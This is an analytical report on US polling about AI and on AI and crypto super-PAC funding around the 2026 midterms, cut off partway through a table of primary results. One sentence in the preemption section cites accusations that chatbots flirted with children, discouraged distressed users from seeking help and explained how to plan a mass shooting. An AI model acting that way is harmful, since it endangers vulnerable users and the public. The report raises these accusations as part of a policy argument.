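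Some of those clients have a stake in AI policy. The firm's site displays the logos of Google, Microsoft and Meta among the companies it has worked for, and Google commissioned it to study AI's opportunities in Asia and the Pacific. Public First's *Team* describes its technology director's work with Google and Meta on "compelling policy positions". A firm with such clients has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Public First has also polled the public about extreme risks, including AI, for the Center for Long Term Resilience, according to its list of published polls.

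There is little sign that commercial interests softened the April results. The figures were unwelcome to the big AI companies, and a pollster trying to please them could have avoided asking about candidates whose backers want looser rules. Politico had its own interest in a striking story, but it did not present pluralities as majorities. Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, according to its *How We Help Clients*. It has also published full tables for at least one earlier American poll for Politico, on tariffs (Walkden, 2025, *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs*). Such tables let outsiders check the group sizes and the exact shares behind phrases such as "nearly half".

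The firm's name has caused confusion because the Public First Action network has a super PAC registered as "Public First", the name on its FEC filing for April to June 2026. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) called the recipient of Anthropic's money "a political advocacy group called Public First". A reader of that story could easily conclude that a group funded by an AI company had conducted the Politico Poll, which would be a serious conflict of interest if it were true.

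The pollster and the super PAC appear to share only a name. The pollster's head of polling has led its team since 2019, while the super PAC registered in December 2025, according to Citation Needed, a publication that tracks political money. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network's party affiliates, and neither appears in the pollster's account of its founders and owners. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) does not list the pollster among the super PAC's donors up to 30 September 2026. Most of the large individual donors it lists work for Anthropic. These records contain no evidence of a payment between the pollster and the network, but they cannot rule one out because the network's nonprofit keeps its own donors private.

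## Do other polls find the same wariness, and how much does AI matter to voters?

Several pollsters who choose people at random have found the same wariness, so the doubts about Public First's volunteer panel matter less. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey in which interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys of a randomly recruited panel, one in late winter and one in summer, with mostly the same people answering both. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports a Fox News poll that sampled a national list of registered voters a few days after the Politico Poll.

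| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Wary | Favourable | Wary share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first wave | 17 Feb–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | 62% |
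| Politico Poll | 11–14 April | 2,035 adults | Whether risks outweigh benefits | 43% | 33% | 57% |
| Balara (Fox News) | 17–20 April | 1,001 registered voters | Favourable or unfavourable opinion of AI | 54% | 43% | 56% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second wave | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 68% |

The raw percentages are hard to compare because the pollsters offered different answers. Annenberg's respondents could say that AI's effects would be equally positive and negative, and 35% did so in the summer. In the Fox News poll, only 3% gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion. The last column leaves out everyone who did not take a side. On that measure, Annenberg's respondents look more negative than Fox's, although their raw figure for the summer was 15 points lower. The correction is rough, since people in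 the middle may not lean the same way as the rest.

On this measure, the Politico Poll found less wariness than most other polls. This could be because people who volunteer for online surveys are a little friendlier to technology, but Fox's random sample of voters was no more wary.

### Pace and regulation

AP-NORC found 64% of adults saying AI is developing too fast, against 44% in Politico's poll, but opinion probably soured less between April and the autumn than that gap suggests. In a Fox News poll in late January, 59% of voters already said AI was moving too quickly, while 33% thought the pace about right and 6% too slow, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, a round-up of polls from early 2026. The AP-NORC poll, which questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, found a similar split, with about a quarter thinking the pace right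 and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Nearly everyone in those two polls picked one of the three answers. Public First let people say they didn't know, at least on the question about risks and benefits, and that option usually draws some people from every other answer. Most of the 20-point gap therefore probably comes from differences in method. Questions that sound alike can also measure different things. The 51% who told Quinnipiac that AI was moving faster than they expected were reporting surprise, and some of them may have welcomed the pace.

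Every poll finds that a large majority wants the government to do more to regulate AI. In Annenberg's summer wave, 68% said the government had done too little and 8% too much, and 74% told Quinnipiac it was not doing enough. Like Politico's two-thirds, these figures combine people who want modest rules with people who want strict ones. A January Ipsos poll, which FiftyPlusOne also cites, asked how large a role the government should have in overseeing AI. Half wanted a major role and 41% a minor one. Only 9% wanted no role, which is what critics accuse the industry of wanting.

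The alternatives a poll question offers can affect whether a policy appears to have majority support. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) is an advocacy group's online poll of 1,007 likely voters. When one question offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the choice was between the same ban and mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban. A leading question in the same poll first asserted that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI, then asked whether people agreed that Congress should address it, and 84% did.

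The institute separated two groups that the Politico Poll combined. Half of its respondents said states should be free to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, which is roughly Senator Blackburn's position. The other two answers, that states should set their own rules or that they should not regulate AI at all, were each chosen by no more than a fifth. Annenberg, like Public First, found that people preferred the federal government to take the lead, by 52% to 15%, with 33% unsure. Leading the Future can't count most of these people as supporters of preemption while there is no federal law to replace the state ones.

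### Local data centres

Opposition to new local data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, clearly rose in 2026, from 49% in the first Annenberg wave to 61% by the summer. Support fell from 21% to 14%. Over the same months, views of AI's impact and of regulation changed by no more than chance could explain, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

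The evidence for this rise is unusually solid for a comparison of two polls, because the same 1,241 people answered both, so a different mix of respondents can't explain it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 7 to 17 points. Opposition rose in almost every group, including Republicans (39% to 54%), Democrats (57% to 69%) and people aged 65 or over (41% to 57%). By August protesters were rallying in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres.

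The level of opposition to local data centres is harder to establish than the change in it. In March, Annenberg found 49% opposed and 21% in favour, while Quinnipiac found 65% opposed and 24% in favour. Annenberg asked about "new data centers" in the respondent's area and offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose. Quinnipiac asked about "an AI data center" in the respondent's community. In Public First's January survey for Politico, supporters of a local data centre outnumbered opponents by 37% to 28%. FiftyPlusOne compared three pollsters' wording and found that support fell as the question placed the site closer to home.

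In the January survey, nearly a third of the data centre's supporters withdrew their support if it added $5 a month to local households' costs, and only a third still supported it at $50. Electricity costs were also the most common objection in Quinnipiac's poll, where 72% of opponents chose them from a list of three, ahead of water use (64%) and noise (41%).

Later polls suggest that opposition did not fall. The UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people published in September, found 65% against a local data centre and 11% in favour, with about a quarter neutral. Its format was close to Annenberg's, so the two can reasonably be compared. Republicans were opposed by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest MAGA supporters were opposed by 42% to 25%. Respondents' reasons included distrust of AI and the industry, but also concerns about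 water and other natural resources, disruption to the neighbourhood and utility bills. People can therefore oppose a data centre without having a view on AI, which may be why opposition rose so much while opinion of AI did not change.

Opinion of AI itself soured earlier. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) suggested some recovery in the autumn, with AI at 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. One swing could easily be noise, and AP-NORC's 64% came from the week before.

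### Do people who use AI like it more?

Other polling finds some of the same wariness, especially among people who don't use AI. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users. Among people who had used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected it to be bad, the same share that expected it to be good. The gap between users and non-users remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, education, income and several other characteristics. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once the researchers controlled for how much they used it.

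Americans grew warier of AI even as more of them used it. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, according to Quinnipiac, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. Surveys can't easily show whether using AI makes people less wary, as the industry might hope, because people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to try it.

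Heavy users also share most of the specific complaints. In the summer, 57% of them expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 58% of people who never used it. Their opposition to data centres rose from 48% in the first wave to 60%, compared with 64% among non-users, so regular use did not prevent opposition from growing once the issue became prominent. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

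Younger adults were warier of AI than older adults, the reverse of the usual pattern for a new technology. In the same wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, and young adults were also the most opposed to local data centres. Younger people vote less in midterms than older people, so some of the wariness in these polls comes from people who were unlikely to vote.

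### How much weight does AI carry?

Wariness can lose a candidate votes only if it outweighs other things the voter cares about. Pollsters call an issue's importance relative to other issues its salience. An open-ended question, which respondents answer in their own words, is a good test of salience because a list would suggest answers to them.

*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey conducted from 6 to 12 July. Pew asked 1,793 randomly recruited adults which one issue they would most like congressional candidates in their district to talk about. Only 2% named technology or AI. Economic subjects drew 27%, including 14% for the cost of living and wages, and immigration drew 7%. More than a quarter had no answer.

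In the same survey, 49% of adults said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. If all of the 2% who put technology or AI first were in that group, they would make up about one in 25 of it. Another 2% named corruption or money in politics, which Senator Murphy wants Democrats to campaign on.

The question probably understates how much AI matters to voters. It allowed only one answer, so a voter who ranks AI second counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Some people who answered "jobs" or "cost of living" may have been thinking of automation or a data centre's effect on electricity bills. But even if the true share were three times as large, it would still be much smaller than the 44% who told Public First that AI was developing too quickly.

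One likely reason is that people expect AI to hurt the country more than it hurts them, while grocery bills affect them directly. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Balara reports that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation, while 43% said it made no difference to their personal lives.

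By September AI was in the news far more. Leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in its story on the AP-NORC poll, and data centres had become prominent in major races. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, wrote that fears about the technology had "burst into the open". The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Because the question was about AI, the result doesn't show how many of these voters would have rejected a candidate they liked on prices or immigration.

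Exit polls cover only people who voted, so they don't count adults who stayed at home. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their communities. But CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the Republicans' losses in November were due to economic issues, which had helped Trump win in 2024. Concerns about data centres and the economy may overlap, since the price of electricity is also an economic issue.

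Crypto seems to have mattered even less. Pew's categories for the July answers included technology and AI, taxes, term limits and Social Security, but not crypto, so anyone who named it must be among the 2% for technology, the economic answers or the 9% under "other". That agrees with the later Politico Poll, in which 4% of Americans said they would weigh a candidate's position on crypto. Both results concern how much crypto matters to voters, so they can't be used to check the 45% figure for people who think crypto is not worth the risk. The industry's opponents also have less to organise around, because crypto has no equivalent of the local data centre, which can turn a vague dislike into a neighbourhood dispute.

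### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Politico's 3-point gap between Harris's and Trump's voters on the pace of AI looks too small compared with the gaps in other polls. AP-NORC found in September that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Annenberg's summer wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap was narrower in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The parties split on Fox's question about their general opinion of AI, with 53% of Republicans holding a favourable view and 61% of Democrats an unfavourable one. Democrats are more wary, but a majority of Republicans agrees with them on most of the specific questions.

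Most polls did not give the Democrats a clear lead on AI, although the public's wariness ought to help them. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it, according to the Associated Press.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara (Fox News) | April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Daniller and colleagues (Pew) | July | 21% | 24% | 51% neither |
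| Rothschild (New York Times/Siena) | September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |

Much of the difference again comes from which answers the polls offered. When Pew and AP-NORC let people say "neither", it was the most common answer by a wide margin. In Pew's survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI, compared with 33% on the budget deficit and 21% on immigration. In the polls where almost everyone picked a party, many people were probably choosing the one they usually vote for.

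The New York Times/Siena result attracted attention because AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led. Democrats were ahead by 7 points on both the economy and immigration and by 8 on the cost of living. But the Republicans' 2-point lead on AI was within the margin of error, and results varied widely by age: Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac had Democrats 13 points ahead on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from September, found a significant Democratic advantage too. Many voters probably had no settled view, so small differences in wording and sampling shifted the results; opinion is unlikely to have swung by 15 points in two weeks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% offered no opinion on which party was better on AI, while no more than 6% did so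 on any of the other six issues.

Neither party had given voters a clear position on AI. Rothschild writes that Trump wanted to build AI as fast as possible while other Republicans were more cautious, and that Democrats called the issue urgent but could not agree on what to do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) had found the same uncertainty in a spring survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight areas of policy. On regulating AI, 24% said she would have done about the same, the highest share for any of the eight.

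Views on AI were still partisan, though. In that survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have regulated AI better. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight but still large, and it shows how readily people answer along party lines when a question names two politicians. A Republican who worries about AI is therefore unlikely to vote for a Democrat over it in a general election.

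In a party primary, voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. Only about half of the people in each party told AP-NORC that their own side was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party. Those doubters could vote against an industry's favoured candidate without crossing party lines, if they knew which candidate that was and cared enough about AI to vote on it.

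## Who pays for the AI and crypto super PACs, and what do they want from Congress?

In 2026, AI money went to both sides of the argument over regulation, so voters who want to punish the industry have to work out which candidates it supports. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on congressional races, mainly backing candidates it thought would favour light federal rules. The Public First Action network spent about $26 million, mostly on candidates who wanted stronger safeguards, and its best-known donor, Anthropic, is one of the largest AI companies. The crypto industry was more united, because the three companies that supplied most of its money wanted the same bill.

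The two industries' super PACs had raised more than $321 million by May 2026, according to Moore's count of 14 federal and state committees. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that they eventually spent $250 million on federal races. About $170 million of that came from crypto groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI groups' share at $79 million.

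### Leading the Future

Four people gave nearly all of Leading the Future's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The other named donors gave far less. Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, the Democratic arm. A company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican arm. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, as Duong points out, so all four main donors have a stake in OpenAI.

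The lead super PAC had raised $75.1 million by spring and almost nothing afterwards. The network's total was only $80.8 million at the end of the cycle, including about $5 million that Think Big had received since July.

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), and more than $140 million by mid-April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). FEC filings accounted for only about $76 million of the $140 million. The announced totals included nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors, and may also have included unpaid pledges. At least some of the difference was probably cash held by the nonprofits, because the network said it began 2026 with $70 million in cash, about $19 million more than its super PACs had raised by then.

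Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog that wants tighter campaign finance rules, probably overstated the lead super PAC's receipts in a complaint to the FEC. It listed $25 million from each of the two founders and another $50 million from their firm, which would bring the total to $125.1 million. The super PAC itself reported exactly $50 million less, so the complaint seems to count the founders' money twice. Duong's figures also leave at most about $50 million for the lead super PAC, since they show the firm and its founders giving $74 million to the main AI and crypto super PACs combined, about $24 million of it to Fairshake.

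The lead super PAC passes money to its party arms, Think Big and American Mission, and buys no advertisements itself. Each arm had received $10 million by the end of April. Over the whole cycle, Think Big spent $18.7 million and American Mission $16.3 million. A third arm, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres, spent another $2.5 million from mid-October. Half of the network's spending supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22% opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law.

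Stan reports that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. That leaves roughly $23 million that it raised but did not spend for or against federal candidates. Some of this paid for polling, research and consultants, and some went to state politics, including a Florida committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. A tally of federal advertisements therefore understates what the donors paid for.

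### The Public First Action network

A nonprofit, Public First Action, supplies most of this network's money. It funds a lead super PAC, a Democratic arm called Jobs and Democracy PAC and a Republican arm called Defending Our Values. Its stated aims are AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group announced the $80 million total on 30 June and said a quarter of it had arrived in the previous ten days. The organisers credited a backlash over the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation.

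Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026, on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. At the end of June, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing more. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links to a 22 July Reuters report about a $20 million Anthropic donation, which may be a second gift, but Citation Needed's *Public First* still listed only one in October.

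If the nonprofit can't pass Anthropic's money to its super PACs, everything it does pass to them must come from other donors, whom it doesn't name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed this out in the spring, when the unexplained sum was at least $5.5 million. By 30 September it had grown to about $24 million. That was roughly four-fifths of everything the three super PACs had raised, excluding transfers between them, according to figures from Transformer and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The donors to Leading the Future's super PACs are much easier to identify, although both networks also run nonprofits that keep their donors private.

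The condition also does less to keep Anthropic out of elections than it appears to. If the nonprofit spends the company's gift on salaries, research and advertisements about AI policy, it can send the super PACs money from other donors that it might otherwise have needed for salaries. Anthropic's dollars would stay out of federal races, but the network would still have more to spend on those races.

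Anthropic's employees can give their own money to super PACs without any such condition. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to the lead super PAC on 4 May, and four colleagues gave another $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June the super PAC transferred $2 million to the Democratic arm, which was supporting Bores in a primary on 23 June. The super PAC's report for April to June was not due until July, so voters in that primary could not have learned from it who had paid. Employees of Anthropic's competitors gave smaller amounts, including $250,000 from someone at Google DeepMind and $5,000 from someone at OpenAI. There is therefore disagreement over regulation within some companies as well as between them.

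The network leaned towards Democrats, while Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates leaned towards Republicans. By 1 December the network's Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million and its Republican arm $7.9 million. Brad Carson, one of the network's founders, expected it to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to a summer article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), but Transformer's records for the two party arms list only 16 candidates.

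Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would help its business, since a large company can afford strict safety requirements more easily than a start-up can. That motive is plausible, but light rules would just as obviously help Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI. Donors on both sides have a stake in the outcome, so their motives are a poor guide to which policy is better.

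### Smaller AI groups

The two large networks spent about $64 million of the $79 million in AI money, so smaller groups spent about $15 million, though some announced much more. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports Republicans, pledged more than $100 million in March. Former Trump campaign official Taylor Budowich leads the group, which is close to David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, places it on Leading the Future's side, among the groups that want one national framework.

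Meta promised $65 million to two groups that support candidates for state office: the super PAC Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Duong found that the groups Meta supports had been active mostly in state legislative races. This spending makes sense if Meta expects states to keep writing AI laws, whatever it hopes Congress will do.

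Groups on the other side were much smaller. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with support from tech workers, wants strong safety rules and protection for workers. It had nearly $400,000 in the bank in mid-2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). You Can Push Back is the project of one man, Chris Larsen, who planned to spend $3.5 million on the campaign for Bores. Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's three main donors, so some of the money behind the campaign for stricter AI rules also came from crypto.

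Totals for "the AI industry" hide this disagreement. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It describes them as a small group trying to elect candidates who will advance "their preferred policies". The total helps show how few people supply the money, but it doesn't measure how much the industry spent against regulation, because it includes both Brockman's gifts and Anthropic's, which paid for opposing campaigns.

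### Fairshake and its new rivals

Fairshake had $64 million left over from 2024 and had raised another $129 million by early 2026, according to White. Almost all of the new money came from Coinbase ($56 million), Ripple ($48 million) and Andreessen Horowitz ($24 million). The network had spent $154.5 million by the end of the cycle, compared with about $133 million in 2024.

Two newer crypto groups support Republicans, and specifically Trump. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, the twin founders of the Gemini exchange, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 but nothing for 2026. Instead, they gave about $21 million in Bitcoin to their own Digital Freedom Fund. The fund had sold little of the Bitcoin by spring and had bought no advertisements by late July. The Fellowship PAC announced $100 million in commitments in September 2025, but its first filing showed no money. It later raised $11 million, including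 $10 million from Cantor Fitzgerald, the Wall Street firm now controlled by the sons of Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

White attributes these new groups to frustration with Fairshake's support for Democrats in 2024. Yet by election day, crypto super PACs had spent $125.5 million to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats, according to White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, puts their combined resources at about $260 million, so they may have up to $90 million left for the next elections, depending on how much of the total was in Bitcoin and what they spent on other things.

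| Network | Main named donors | Raised by its super PACs | Spent on federal races | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $80.8 million | $37.6 million | One light national AI rulebook |
| Public First Action network | Anthropic employees; most money has no named source | About $30 million by 30 September | $26.4 million by 1 December | Stronger AI safeguards; no preemption |
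| Fairshake | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | $129 million by early 2026, plus $64 million left over | $154.5 million | The CLARITY Act |
| Digital Freedom Fund | Winklevoss twins | $22.4 million by mid-2026 | Nothing by 28 July | Trump's crypto agenda |
| Fellowship PAC | Cantor Fitzgerald | $11 million by mid-2026 | $7 million by 28 July | Trump's crypto agenda |

Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman also gave to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. By the summer, Andreessen Horowitz had given $115.5 million to political groups, including MAGA Inc., more than any other donor in the cycle, according to a New York Times count that Duong cites. Crypto companies and their executives had given $74 million to Trump's committees by early 2026.

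None of these totals includes lobbying, which companies report separately to Congress each quarter. Campaign Legal Center describes lobbying as the next stage of the same effort, because it continues after the winners take office. Lawmakers also take a lobbyist's request more seriously when the client has a well-funded super PAC.

### The Delaware companies

Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that a super PAC's reports to the FEC list the money it received, its payments and its independent expenditures on separate schedules. The committee must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Leading the Future's arms nominally followed this rule but revealed very little. By the end of April 2026, Think Big had sent 96.8% of its payments to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4% of its payments to another, Summit Ridge Media Group.

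Campaign Legal Center investigated Lantern and Summit Ridge for the complaint it filed on 5 May. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. Lantern had no other known client, and Summit Ridge's only other known client was the Florida committee that Leading the Future funds. Yet on paper the two companies together supplied almost everything a campaign needs, including polling, television advertisements, direct mail, text messages and consulting. Summit Ridge also received money for "banking fees". Campaign Legal Center concludes in the complaint that the companies exist to pass money to the firms that did the work.

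The arrangement hides the consultants, pollsters and advertising firms, but not the donors or which candidates the advertisements were about. A consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC could carry plans from one to the other, which may count as illegal coordination. Outsiders can't look for a shared consultant if the super PAC's reports don't name its consultants.

The law on this point is less clear than the complaint suggests. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list its advertising firm's subcontractors. The firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that the two Delaware companies fail all of these tests. It also cites Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana, who paid a phone-bank company through his media firm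 to hide the company's connection to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated that as a violation. But in 2022 three commissioners defended their votes to dismiss a similar complaint by saying that a committee must name a subcontractor only if the firm it pays is merely a conduit. Campaign Legal Center's complaint calls that view legally flawed.

Even under the commissioners' test, the two companies look more like conduits than advertising agencies, but the evidence is circumstantial. The complaint does not establish who owns or runs the companies, and a real firm could have hired subcontractors for all of these services. Investigators could settle the question by asking for the companies' bank records and contracts.

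The sums kept growing after the complaint, which had counted about $10.6 million. Sledge's investigation in October found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through the companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) cites that investigation but gives higher figures, $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment but had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested that the real vendors may not want the public to know they work for AI super PACs. If she is right, the industry's reputation was already making suppliers avoid public association with it. The FEC still lacked the quorum it needs to act on the complaint.

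### Preemption of state AI laws

Thirty-eight states passed AI laws in 2025, according to Moore. The laws cover subjects such as deepfake videos, chatbots that don't disclose what they are, and consumer protection. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 in favour of a single national framework, but a president generally can't cancel state laws by order, so the industry needs Congress to do it.

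The best argument for preemption is that, without it, one large state can set AI policy for the whole country, although voters in the other 49 had no say. A developer spends heavily to train one model and then offers it in every state. It can't easily build a different model for each, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Keeping track of 50 sets of rules is also hardest for small companies, which can't afford large legal departments. The industry adds that the delay would give China an advantage, Stan reports. Some of the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks, are national problems, so it makes sense for the federal government to deal with them.

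Opponents ask what would protect people once the state laws were gone. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that failed in the Senate in 2025 would have put no federal safeguards in their place. Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes Leading the Future, cites accusations that chatbots have flirted with children, discouraged users in distress from seeking help and explained how to plan a mass shooting. A state can pass a law against such things within months. If Congress took that power away, people would have to wait for federal rules, and Congress had shown little sign of agreeing on any.

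The two arguments are partly about different bills, so they conflict less than they seem to. A federal law with strict safety requirements would give companies a single rulebook and address most of the opponents' objection, while banning state laws without setting any requirements would address none of it. Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. That would protect people in every state but not give the industry the uniformity it wants.

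Leading the Future wants light national rules that states can't exceed. Moore reports that Public First Action "strongly supports" state efforts on AI safety and opposes federal preemption. A voter could easily agree with half of each position and want a single set of strict national rules. Neither network was asking for that, at least not as its main demand.

Both networks invoke China, so concern about it doesn't settle their dispute. Leading the Future argues that state laws slow the country in a race with China. Chris Stewart, the Republican co-founder of Public First Action, said in the group's June press release that keeping "our most advanced technology out of the hands of adversaries like China" was not a partisan issue. A national law could try to address both Leading the Future's concern about speed and Stewart's about security.

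The industry tried again after its 2025 defeat, as the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute that studies money in politics, had expected. It had not succeeded by the midterms. Two days after the election, Stan still described a national rulebook that overrides state laws as something Leading the Future wanted. State laws therefore remained the main rules written specifically for AI. If the network could not win in the last weeks of the old Congress, it would have to make its case to the new one.

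### The CLARITY Act

The crypto industry achieved one of its two main goals before most of the 2026 spending, when Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. The act regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The other goal, passing the CLARITY Act, was more important to the industry because that act would decide who regulates most other tokens.

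The Securities and Exchange Commission treats an asset as a security if people buy it as an investment in someone else's business. Companies that issue or trade securities must register and publish detailed information about them. Crypto companies have long complained that they find out which tokens the commission considers securities only when it sues them. The CLARITY Act would define the boundary in law and put most tokens under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Supporters say this would let honest companies plan and raise money in the United States. Critics answer that the rule could be clear but still weak, and that buyers would lose some of the protection that investors in shares have.

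The industry also wanted a statute because a future president could appoint regulators who would reverse the agencies' policies on crypto, many of which had been relaxed under Trump. White describes "palpable anxiety" about this among companies and officials. A law is much harder to undo than an agency's policy because only Congress can do it. This explains why the industry spent more on congressional races than it had in 2024, even with so many allies in the administration.

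The House had passed the bill in July 2025. In the Senate, it ran into two disputes largely unrelated to which agency should be in charge. Banks objected to letting crypto companies pay customers something like interest on stablecoins, because customers might then move their savings out of bank accounts. Many Democrats objected to the Trump family's crypto businesses, which the president could help by signing the bill. The Senate Banking Committee approved it on 14 May 2026 after months of negotiation.

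Bernie Moreno, the Ohio senator whom Fairshake helped elect in 2024, told an industry conference that the end of May was in effect the deadline for passing the bill. Congress missed that deadline, and an article from the summer on Representative Lieu's website still described the bill as having made "significant progress", which implies that it had not become law. If both chambers have not passed the bill when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again with the members elected in November.

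## What did the money buy in the 2026 primaries?

When Politico published the poll on 3 May, North Carolina, Texas and Illinois had already voted, and the most expensive AI contest, in Manhattan, was seven weeks away. Crypto groups had spent at least $28 million by the spring, up from about $22 million at the same point in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune. AI groups had spent less. Transformer counted $11.7 million before the Texas runoffs of 26 May, of which $8.15 million came from groups that want light rules and $3.56 million from groups that want stronger safeguards.

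The table lists the main early races. The sums come from Transformer, White, the Texas Tribune and Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*.

| Primary | Candidate | Industry money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th, Republican | Chris Gober | $747,550 for, from Leading the Future | Won without a runoff |
| Texas 8th, Republican | Jessica Steinmann | $511,025 for, from Leading the Future; about $771,000 for, from Fairshake | Won without a runoff |
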